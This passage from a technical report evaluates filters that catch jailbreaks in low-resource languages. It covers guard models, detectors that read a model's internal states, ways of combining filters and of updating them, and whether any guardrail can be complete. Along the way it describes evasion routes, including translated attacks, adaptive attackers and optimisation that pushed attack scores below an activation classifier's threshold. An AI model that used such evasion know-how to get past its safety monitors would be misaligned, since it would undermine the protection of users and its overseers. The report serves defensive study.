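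In 11 languages that weren't in its training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese, the larger CREST model had an average F1 of 0.85 on six test sets, compared with 0.86 in English. The team didn't test any other guards in those languages, because most guards don't officially support them. But a guard can work in a language it doesn't officially support, as MrGuard did, so it's unclear how much CREST improves on the alternatives there.

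The average also includes HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, so a filter that blocks too much can still score well on it. JailbreakBench is more informative if the team used both its harmful and its harmless prompts, as the scores suggest. The smaller CREST model scored 0.70 there in English, 0.67 in Pashto, 0.66 in Hausa and 0.62 in Thai, while a filter that blocked every prompt would score 0.67. The larger model scored 0.78 in English and 0.69 to 0.78 in the 11 unseen languages. Even at 0.78, a filter that catches 80 percent of the attacks also blocks about a quarter of the harmless requests. Only the smaller model is available for download.

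CREST's training data and most of its non-English tests were machine-translated, so the results may partly reflect how well it handles translated text. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of prompts collected from particular cultures, the larger model scored 0.57 and the smaller one 0.69, while PolyGuard scored 0.76. The larger model did better on prompts that mix languages, scoring 0.92 against 0.91 for PolyGuard and 0.53 for DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard. A detector trained this way will probably handle translated or mixed-language attacks better than culture-specific requests.

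Atil and colleagues tried a lighter kind of training, fitting a small classifier to embeddings of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain harmful requests. They then applied it to answers from other models. On those models' answers to plain requests, its best F1 was 0.68. It caught 89 percent of the bad answers, but 45 percent of the answers it blocked were acceptable. On answers to jailbreak prompts, the best scores were 0.87 and 0.89, and the team concludes that the classifier generalises well to jailbreaks.

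Those higher scores could reflect a larger share of bad answers. Suppose that 20 percent of the answers to plain requests were bad, compared with 50 percent of the answers to jailbreaks. A classifier with the same catch rate and false-positive rate on both could then have an F1 of 0.68 on the plain requests and 0.86 on the jailbreaks. Whatever explains the higher scores, the team also found that adding the user's request to the answer improved the classifier with all three embedding models they tried. A filter that checks answers should therefore receive the request as well.

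## Reading the internal states of an open model

A deployer can read the numbers that a model computes before it writes anything, instead of having a guard model or a prompted judge write out a verdict. Researchers call these numbers activations, or internal states. At each layer, the model computes one list of numbers for every token. In Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 32 layers, each list has 2,560 numbers. Such models process text from left to right, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole prompt, and most filters use that one.

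If the target model is available only through an API, the activations have to come from a small open helper model, which processes each query before the target does but doesn't answer it. The helper has to understand the user's language, but it doesn't have to resemble the target, because a request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues estimate that their method adds less than 0.001 percent to the computation needed to process a prompt. That figure applies to a firm that hosts the target itself and reads activations it has already computed. If the firm rents the target, the helper's entire run is extra computation.

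### Distance from two averages

In February 2025, Chrabąszcz and colleagues introduced the Latent Prototype Moderator. It runs prompts labelled safe or unsafe through a model and averages the activations of each group. The two averages are the prototypes, and a new query gets the label of the nearer one.

Ordinary distance would treat all the numbers in the list alike, although some vary a lot between harmless prompts and others hardly at all. The method uses the Mahalanobis distance instead, which takes this variation into account:

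d_c(h) = √[ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) ]

Here h is the query's activations, μ_c is the average of group c, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the numbers varied independently, the formula would amount to dividing each difference by its usual spread before computing the distance. The two distances then give a probability:

P(unsafe) = exp(−d_unsafe) / [ exp(−d_unsafe) + exp(−d_safe) ]

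A query at a distance of 1 from the unsafe average and 3 from the safe one gets a probability of 0.88.

The 2026 version adds the learned layer weights discussed earlier, so it does not meet the no-retraining condition. The table gives the average F1 on eight test sets, and the methods in the middle two columns do not need learned weights.

| Model read | Last layer, ordinary distance | Last layer, Mahalanobis | Several layers, learned weights |
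|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The choice of distance matters much more than the learned weights, so a deployer who cannot train anything loses little by reading only the last layer. On the same sets, WildGuard, the best guard model in the comparison, scored 0.89 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.80.

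Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested refusing every flagged prompt. The attack success rate, which had ranged from 21 to 78 percent across the four models, fell to between 15 and 18 percent. The refusal rate for harmless prompts, which had ranged from 2 to 6 percent, rose to about 6 percent. The team reported a false positive rate of about 1 percent on benign prompts in a separate test, so the harmless prompts in this one were probably harder to classify.

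The main results use the training portion of a public dataset, but about 1,000 labelled prompts were enough for competitive accuracy. A small firm is unlikely to write that many itself but can download them. A version of Llama 3 with only 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of about 0.85, so the method is feasible on modest hardware. A model trained to follow instructions is the better choice, because models without that training did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Letting a reasoning model generate its reasoning before its activations were read improved F1 by at most 0.005.

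### Votes from a hundred examples

kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues presented in July 2026, doesn't average its examples. It keeps 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts and lets those most similar to the query vote. Ronchetti sets out the calculation in his audit of the method:

1. The helper processes each example, preceded by an instruction to judge whether the input is allowed, and the software stores the last token's activations at nine evenly spaced layers.
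2. The software rescales every number using the average and spread of that number across the 100 examples.
3. It processes the query in the same way and finds the 13 closest examples at each layer. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
4. The closest examples vote, with nearer ones counting for more.

The score at one layer is

s_layer = Σ (y_i / d_i) / Σ (1 / d_i)

where y is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. The activation score is a weighted average across the nine layers. A layer gets more weight if its safe and unsafe examples lie far apart compared with the spread within each group. The software calculates these weights directly from the examples, without any optimisation.

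The method gets a second score by taking the same kind of vote with a separate embedding model. It treats a score as more confident the further it is from 0.5. If one score's confidence is higher by more than 0.1, the method uses only that score. Otherwise, it combines the two, weighting each in proportion to its confidence.

Suppose only three examples vote, at distances of 0.2 (unsafe), 0.4 (safe) and 0.5 (unsafe). Their votes weigh 5, 2.5 and 2, so the score is 7 / 9.5, or 0.74. If every layer gives the same result, the activation score is also 0.74, with a confidence of 0.24. An embedding score of 0.20 has a confidence of 0.30, which is close enough to 0.24 that the filter blends the two scores into a final score of 0.44. An embedding score of 0.10 has a confidence of 0.40, so it overrides the activation score, and the query passes with a final score of 0.10.

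That rule could fail in other languages because the standard embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was built for English and could give a Swahili query a score that is far from 0.5 but wrong. A deployer with Swahili-speaking customers would need to switch to a multilingual model such as BGE-M3 or leave out the embedding score.

The security company Mindgard developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University. In Mindgard's summary of the results, Abdelfattah and colleagues report that kNNGuard achieved an average F1 of 0.874 across six domains and took about 47 milliseconds per prompt. The best comparable guard, which checks whether a prompt is on topic, scored 0.827 and took 126 milliseconds. Building kNNGuard's bank of 100 examples took 7.95 seconds.

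The overall average F1 of 0.874 overstates how well kNNGuard filters jailbreaks. Three of the six domains test whether a prompt or an output belongs in a coding or medical application, and kNNGuard's F1 there was 0.991, 0.993 and 0.953. The other three domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) must therefore average about 0.77. The summary also reports an average error of 26.3 percent, which is the false-positive rate plus the share of unsafe prompts missed. If the coding and medical domains contributed little of that, the combined error in the other three was close to 50 percent. A filter that blocked 10 percent of harmless prompts and missed 40 percent of attacks would have the same total.

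Neither method comes with a test across languages. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compare models and types of prompt, and the summary of kNNGuard breaks its results down by domain. It is therefore an inference that either method, given English examples, would catch a Swahili attack, and this depends on whether a model's activations reflect harm in Swahili at all.

### Harm that a model registers but doesn't refuse

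Aziz and colleagues tested this directly in June 2026. They measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused English prompts from an existing dataset and translations of them into 22 other languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9 percent in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. GPT-4o mini labelled the refusals. In a human check of 600 responses, most of its mistakes were answers labelled as refusals, so the true refusal rates in the six languages are probably lower.

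A model that answers a harmful request may not have registered the harm, or may have registered it without refusing. To tell these apart, the team computed a harm direction v in the same way as Oppong and colleagues, but from the ten high-resource languages together, and scaled it to length 1. The harmfulness score of a prompt is then

s(x) = h(x) · v

This score separates harmful from harmless prompts well, even in some languages where the models rarely refuse. The direction also affects behaviour. Removing it from the activations at the right layer left Qwen refusing almost no harmful prompts, and adding it made the models refuse many prompts in low-resource languages that they had previously answered. So the models often complied with harmful prompts even when their activations encoded the harm.

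This can be consistent with the finding of Oppong and colleagues that less than a tenth of the English signal survived in Amharic in models of the same families. They measured the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts, while AUC depends on that gap relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose the averages are 10 apart in English and 1 apart in Amharic, so that a tenth of the signal survives. If the Amharic scores within each group have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the AUC is still about 0.99.

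The team also trained a small classifier on ten such directions, adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Given the same examples, it roughly matched or beat OmniGuard, which trains a larger classifier on activations. If the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, the software added the direction to the model's activations to encourage a refusal. Otherwise, the software removed the direction.

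This remedy is a form of steering, so a firm that rents its target model can't use it. Aziz and colleagues describe their interventions as diagnostics, not safeguards for closed models. But a filter needs only the classifier. The next table compares the remedy with blocking every prompt the classifier flagged, using their results for harmful prompts in the six languages. The last column assumes that the model would answer the unflagged prompts as it did in the experiment.

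| Model | Refused without any remedy | Flagged by the classifier | Answered despite the remedy | Answered if flagged prompts were blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 84.5% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% | 90.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 67.9% | 52.1% | 25.9% |

In all three models, blocking flagged prompts would have worked better than changing the activations, because Qwen and Llama often still answered after the change. In Amharic, the most striking case, Qwen refused 4.4 percent of harmful prompts, while a classifier reading its activations flagged 83.6 percent. A model's refusal rate in a language is therefore a poor guide for deployers choosing a model to filter prompts in that language.

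The classifiers' F1 score across the six languages averaged about 0.91 for Gemma and 0.84 for Qwen. If the same classifiers produced these scores and the catch rates, they also flagged very roughly one harmless prompt in ten with Gemma and one in five with Qwen. The harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, because they were everyday instructions and the harmful ones came from collections of dangerous requests, so the scores may partly reflect subject matter. The team also used everyday instructions as the harmless prompts in its tests on MultiJail and IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts checked by native speakers of Indonesian languages. The best Gemma classifiers reached balanced accuracies of 0.93 and 0.90 on those two sets, but it is unknown how they would treat a harmless question about a risky subject, such as a worried parent asking about paracetamol in Swahili.

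The figures in the table also depend on 64 labelled examples per language, which violates the condition against language-specific tuning. With examples from only the high-resource languages, the remedy widened the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts from 15 to 39 points in Qwen and from 60 to 76 in Gemma, but in Llama the gap shrank from 27 to 19. The evidence therefore supports reading activations instead of answers, but a deployer who can't tune for each language has to choose the helper carefully, and Gemma is clearly the best of these three.

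### When the examples don't resemble the queries

The filter must also handle queries that differ from its examples in ways unrelated to harm, such as length. Ronchetti built kNNGuard banks from prompts of at most 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones, using Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B as helpers.

On prompts from AEGIS2.0, the AUC of the activation score fell from 0.78 to 0.59 with Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.52 with Gemma when prompts exceeded 1,000 tokens. In a second task, checking whether a passage supports an answer, it fell from 0.99 or higher to 0.60 with Qwen and 0.51 with Gemma. The combined score on AEGIS2.0 fell only to 0.76 and 0.69, because the embedding model truncates every text after 256 tokens and so always compared texts of similar length. Someone who looked only at the combined score could have missed the drop in the activation score.

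The main cause is that the last token's activations shift as a text gets longer, whatever its topic. In the passage-checking task, Ronchetti compared the average activations of the stored allowed examples with those of allowed queries. With Qwen, the cosine similarity was 0.84 for short queries and 0.26 for long ones; with Gemma, it was 0.91 and 0.25. Rescaling a long query by the averages of short examples doesn't remove this shift, so the nearest examples may be nearest for reasons unrelated to harm. A second cause is that one list of numbers has to represent thousands of tokens, so a single dangerous sentence may barely affect it.

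Changing only the examples shows how much the mismatch matters. The table gives the AUC on long AEGIS2.0 prompts, averaged over both helpers.

| Setup | Activations | Embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Short and long examples in one bank | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Separate bank for longer prompts | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Separate bank, scores from several parts of the prompt, newer embedding model | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

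The separate bank raised the activation score by 0.17, and scoring several parts of the prompt added another 0.11. But the embedding score with suitable examples was at least as good as the activation score in every row. At least on long English prompts, the helper model added little to what an embedding model could provide with much less compute.

### Testing for a language mismatch

A difference in language could cause a similar shift. Aziz and colleagues found lower scores in low-resource languages along a single direction, but kNNGuard compares all the numbers in the list, including any that mainly reflect the text's language. If those numbers dominate the comparison, every Swahili query will have nearly the same English neighbours, perhaps the few examples that contain foreign names, and will get nearly the same score whether or not it is harmful.

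The Latent Prototype Moderator would probably fail less severely. The query from earlier was at a distance of 1 from the unsafe average and 3 from the safe one. If its Swahili translation is displaced by 10 in a direction unrelated to harm, the distances become √(1 + 100) = 10.05 and √(9 + 100) = 10.44, and the estimated probability that it is unsafe drops from 0.88 to 0.60. The same displacement would raise a harmless counterpart's probability from 0.12 to 0.40. The filter would still rank the two correctly, but a threshold of 0.7 chosen on English prompts would miss the attack.

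Two things may reduce the damage. Earlier research cited by Aziz and colleagues found that models represent some meanings in a form shared between languages. kNNGuard's instruction to judge the input may also make the last token's activations reflect the coming verdict, which should depend less on language than the text does. However, the same instruction didn't prevent the collapse on long prompts. kNNGuard's layer weights don't help either, because they favour the layers that best separate the English examples, and these needn't be the layers where the model represents different languages most alike.

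An experiment modelled on Ronchetti's could answer this question for a given helper. The tester translates the 100 English examples and a separate set of harmful and harmless queries into Swahili, and has a Swahili speaker check the translations. The tester then runs English examples with English queries, English examples with Swahili queries, and Swahili examples with Swahili queries. For each run, the tester reports the AUC, and both error rates at the threshold chosen for English, with separate results for activations and embeddings.

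- If Swahili queries do badly with English examples but well with Swahili ones, the language mismatch is to blame.
- If they do badly with both, the helper probably doesn't register harm in Swahili well enough, and different examples won't fix that.
- If the AUC holds up with English examples but the catch rate at the English threshold falls, the scores have shifted without losing their order.

The tester should compare prompts with similar token counts to avoid mistaking a length effect for a language effect. Models often split text in low-resource languages into more tokens than the equivalent English, so a translated prompt can cross the 256-token mark even though its meaning hasn't changed.

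This test doesn't break the condition against language-specific tuning, because it uses the Swahili examples only to diagnose the problem. If it reveals a mismatch, the deployer could fill one bank with public examples in several languages and use it for every query. Ronchetti's bank of mixed lengths nearly matched the combined AUC of separate banks on long prompts, but lowered the AUC on short prompts by 0.02 to 0.05. The results of Aziz and colleagues suggest that such a bank wouldn't need to contain every customer's language, at least with some helpers. With Gemma, examples from one low-resource language gave an average F1 of 0.912 in that language and 0.908 in another. With Llama, the F1 dropped from 0.804 to 0.628 when the language changed.

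## Combining filters and keeping them current

A deployer who runs two filters on every query has to decide what happens when only one of them flags it. The system can block queries that either filter flags, which stops more attacks but also more harmless queries, or block only those that both flag, which stops fewer of both.

### Either filter or both

Suppose a codebook catches 20 percent of attacks, a guard model catches 70 percent, and each blocks 1 percent of harmless queries. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, the combined catch rates are

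either objects: 1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.70) = 0.76

both object: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

The same formulas give the false-positive rates. The table applies them to a million queries, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook alone | 20% | 1% | 200 | 9,990 |
| Guard alone | 70% | 1% | 700 | 9,990 |
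| Block if either objects | 76% | 1.99% | 760 | 19,880 |
| Block only if both object | 14% | 0.01% | 140 | 100 |

Adding the codebook to the guard under the "either" rule stops 60 more attacks and blocks about 9,900 more harmless queries. The deployer might do better by lowering the guard's threshold instead. If the guard's scores for attacks and harmless queries follow bell curves of equal width, the guard alone would catch about 79 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.99 percent. A second filter is worth adding only if it catches attacks that the better filter would still miss at a lower threshold.

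### When both filters are weak in the same language

Errors are often not independent. For two filters that read the same query, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that get past both:

missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ · √[ m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) ]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example, the miss rates are 0.8 and 0.3, so both filters would miss 24 percent of attacks if ρ were zero. At a correlation of only 0.33, both miss 30 percent, which is every attack the guard misses. The codebook then catches no additional attacks and only adds false alarms.

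A weakness that the filters share in one language is enough to create such a correlation. In the next table, half the attacks are in English and half in Amharic, and the filters' errors are independent within each language.

| | English attacks caught | Amharic attacks caught | All attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Guard | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Either | 97% | 48% | 72% |

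The overall figure falls only from 76 to 72 percent, which hides how poor the protection is in Amharic. Someone who tries both languages will soon use only Amharic, and then 52 percent of the attacks get through.

Small guards seem to share this weakness. In the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, translating a user's request changed more verdicts when the language was rarer. After they subtracted the changes caused by spacing alone, translation changed an average of 1.5 percent of verdicts in French and 4.4 percent in Amharic. All the significant losses in catch rate occurred in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while larger open guards tended to block more harmless actions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't report whether different guards failed on the same actions, which is what ρ measures.

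There is little evidence that pairing a small guard with a frontier model is safer. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also gave them when the researchers withheld the request, so this consistency doesn't show that it can interpret Amharic. Using one model twice is worse. *Agentic Security* (2026), which analyses automated penetration testing, describes two prompts to the same underlying model as one detector with extra delay.

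Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how far the failures of real safeguards overlap. They tested seven on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, attacking each one separately and recording which of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests got through. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation measurably above that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes the failures of any two defences overlap. The safeguards' failures were therefore not independent, but the experiment can't show that similar designs were the cause.

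In the same experiment, the combined safeguards raised more false alarms than expected from their separate results. The researchers set every safeguard that had a threshold to block 1 percent of ordinary instructions. Based on the separate results, the full stack should have refused 60 percent of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83 percent. A deployer therefore has to test the combination it will actually run, in each language.

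### A cheap filter in front of a better one

Engineers often put a fast filter first and send only the queries it flags to a slower, more accurate one. This is a form of the "both" rule. In the example, the codebook flags 10,190 of the million queries, so the guard has to check only about 1 percent of the traffic. The guard clears nearly all the false alarms, but it never checks the 800 attacks that the codebook missed, so the pair can't catch more than 20 percent of the attacks, however accurate the guard is.

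Loosening the codebook's threshold doesn't solve this. On Benchmark 4, the threshold that caught half of the English attacks also flagged 29 percent of the harmless prompts. The guard would have to process nearly a third of the traffic, and the pair would still miss at least half of the attacks.

To catch the attacks the codebook misses, the guard has to check the queries the codebook passes. Those are 99 percent of the queries, so the codebook saves almost no computing. Alanova and colleagues recommend their filter as a first line of defence and suggest adding a language model review. They don't specify which queries the model would review, though this determines whether it would catch any attacks the filter missed.

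Reviewing only flagged queries makes sense when the first filter catches nearly every attack but blocks too many harmless queries. Suppose a guard catches 90 percent of attacks and blocks 20 percent of harmless queries, and a prompted judge that reviews its blocks catches 90 percent of attacks and blocks 5 percent of harmless queries. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 81 percent of attacks and blocks 1 percent of harmless queries, which would just meet the pass marks for ordinary queries. PolyGuard is a better candidate for the first filter than a codebook because it blocks readily.

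### Checking the answer as well as the query

An answer filter can catch attacks that the query filter missed, and it only needs to catch those that drew harmful answers. If 300 of 1,000 attacks pass the query filter and 60 of them draw harmful answers, an answer filter that catches 70 percent of those answers leaves 18.

A disguise in the query also matters less when a filter checks the answer, because the harm is usually visible there. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a guard model that read both prompts and answers cut the attack success rate from 74 to 3 percent. It was the only one of seven safeguards with a large effect, and five of the others had no clear effect. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from checking answers rather than prompts.

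Checking answers has drawbacks too. Every harmless conversation has two chances of triggering a false alarm, as under the "either" rule. The user also has to wait for the whole answer, unless the software checks it in parts as the model writes. An Amharic query usually gets an Amharic answer, so if the same guard checks both, its weakness in Amharic affects both checks. A deployer could translate the answer into English before checking it, which at least makes the two checks fail for different reasons.

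### Languages nobody has tested

A deployer could refuse every query in languages in which it hasn't tested the filter. This requires software that identifies languages, but no training or examples. It blocks every jailbreak attempt in those languages, along with every harmless query.

Suppose 20,000 of a million queries are in Amharic and one in a thousand of those is an attack. Refusing them all stops 20 attacks and turns away 19,980 harmless queries. People who also speak English can ask again in English, and so can attackers. Customers who speak only Amharic lose the service entirely because nobody tested it in their language. Refusal may also leave the main weakness in place, since Zhang and colleagues found some models more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

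*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, notes that a system can respond to a guard's verdict by logging, routing or escalating the request instead of blocking it. A deployer could send queries in untested languages to a stronger judge or a member of staff, or let the assistant answer them only from approved help pages. The downloadable version of the guard in *CREST* did poorly in Hausa, although the guard is meant to cover 100 languages, so it may not be a reliable choice for handling these queries.

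Refusing requests in languages that no customer uses is defensible, as long as the message explains why and offers another way to get help. A firm with Amharic-speaking customers should pay for the test instead.

### Attackers who adapt

Test results also go out of date because attackers change their methods. The guard that let 3 percent of attacks succeed in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment let 19 percent succeed when the attacker was a language model that rewrote its own prompts, even though this attacker had a thirtieth of the search budget.

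Reading a model's internal states gave no protection against an informed attacker. A classifier on Vicuna's middle layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the optimised attacks because the optimisation had moved their scores into the harmless range. The filters that read a helper model's states could have the same problem, although they would be harder to defeat for an attacker who doesn't know which helper the deployer uses.

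### Adding missed attacks to the codebook

Adding an attack to a codebook takes one embedding and no training. Alanova and colleagues propose that deployers group missed attacks by embedding similarity, have several language models check whether each candidate belongs in the codebook and works across languages, and update the codebook periodically. They also suggest adding entries in other languages, which could help where the embedding model matches translations poorly.

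Missed attacks are hard to find because they look like any other passed query in the logs. The deployer has to find them another way, such as through an answer check, a complaint or a member of staff reading a sample. After each refresh, the deployer also has to measure false positives again, since a longer list can only raise scores. A stored attack mainly protects against close variants. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that defences of this type can store an attack only after someone has used it, and that they generalise weakly to variations.

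The firm can download a newer version of a public list without breaking the condition against new data. But once its staff read customers' messages and label some as attacks, the firm is collecting data, even if it adds only ten entries a month. Using a language model to assign the labels reduces the work, but the firm is still collecting data, because someone has to store the messages, check the labels and retest the filter.

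Adding a single entry after a known incident breaches the conditions only trivially, and refusing to add it would be silly. But a standing routine like the one Alanova and colleagues describe is the kind of continuing work that the conditions were meant to spare a small firm. If a vendor did this work and sent out the new entries, as antivirus companies do with descriptions of new viruses, the firm would still meet all three conditions.

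### A guardrail that retrains itself

Ming and colleagues describe a far more ambitious system, which the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its commercial guardrail. The guardrail is a model with 1.7 billion parameters that screens both queries and answers. Each update has five steps:

1. Staff collect examples of a new kind of attack, or the software finds a group of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. It uses BGE-M3 for this, the same embedding model as the codebook filter, but distance from the training data only marks a conversation as new. People decide whether it is harmful.
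2. Three large language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples in Chinese and English.
3. The system checks the samples and keeps mainly those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about.
4. It trains a fresh model on everything kept so far, so that the guardrail doesn't forget older threats.
5. It releases the new version if the F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains further or generates new samples.

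An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours. The effect on two of the threats was large:

| Threat | Catch rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that help people gamble | 42.6% → 98.9% | 17.8% → 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% → 97.7% | 66.9% → 1.7% |

The original guardrail missed most of the gambling requests but blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play prompts, so just adding more attacks to its training data would have made it block even more harmless prompts. Two of the researchers work at Sangfor, where the lead author was an intern, and the test prompts for both threats came mostly from the company's traffic. However, the final version also had an F1 between 0.92 and 0.97 on three sets of attacks that the team reproduced from other researchers' work.

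In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language. Ming and colleagues attribute the failures to the models that write the samples, which are weak in such languages. A cross-lingual filter has to stop this kind of attack, so the failure of automatic updating here matters, although one case is too few to estimate a failure rate.

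This approach requires retraining and new data, so it doesn't meet this report's conditions, and each update ran on eight high-end processors. A small firm could still subscribe to such a guardrail, but it should ask which languages the updates cover, because fast updates in Chinese and English may do little for customers who write in Swahili.

### Whether some prompt can defeat any filter

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, argues that no amount of updating will make filters stop every attack. Vassilev (2026) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. NIST quotes Vassilev's conclusion that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

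The preprint, Vassilev (2025), adapts a version of the theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The argument runs as follows:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text.
2. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of length n or less. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n.
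3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for some x. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it.
4. Writing n into that program takes only about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is shorter than n. But it outputs x, which contradicts the statement it has just proved.
5. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify.

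Vassilev infers from this that some prompts will evade any policy, but the preprint doesn't support that inference well enough. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that output a prompt, and a filter can detect a request for a bomb recipe without determining that length. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a finite rule, and no prompt evades it. Vassilev's definition of alignment does require a system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof doesn't use that requirement.

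The trade-off is clearer in related theorems about programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that no algorithm can block all programs with a given dangerous behaviour and no others, and that a finite blacklist can't cover all the dangerous programs because there are infinitely many. A codebook differs somewhat from such a blacklist because each entry also blocks similar texts. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe only if it succeeds. Certifying that program as harmless means proving that the puzzle has no solution, which no procedure can do for every puzzle. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that such obstacles come from deliberately constructed cases and are not typical. He also stresses that his theorems give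 no probability of harm.

Experience with jailbreaks suggests that Vassilev's conclusion is right, but the conclusion is only that at least one successful prompt exists. It gives no estimate of how many attacks a filter misses, how many harmless queries it blocks or how long an attacker must search. A filter can halve the number of harmful answers even if some prompt can defeat it. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a successful prompt and that new rules can stop prompts that worked against the old ones.

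The conclusion does mean that no one can promise a filter is complete. According to NIST, Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, so that attacks take more resources than attackers have. A small firm that can't train models or collect data has to leave most of the searching and updating to a vendor. It can limit the damage itself, for example by keeping customer records and payments out of the assistant's reach and making sure someone can switch the assistant off.
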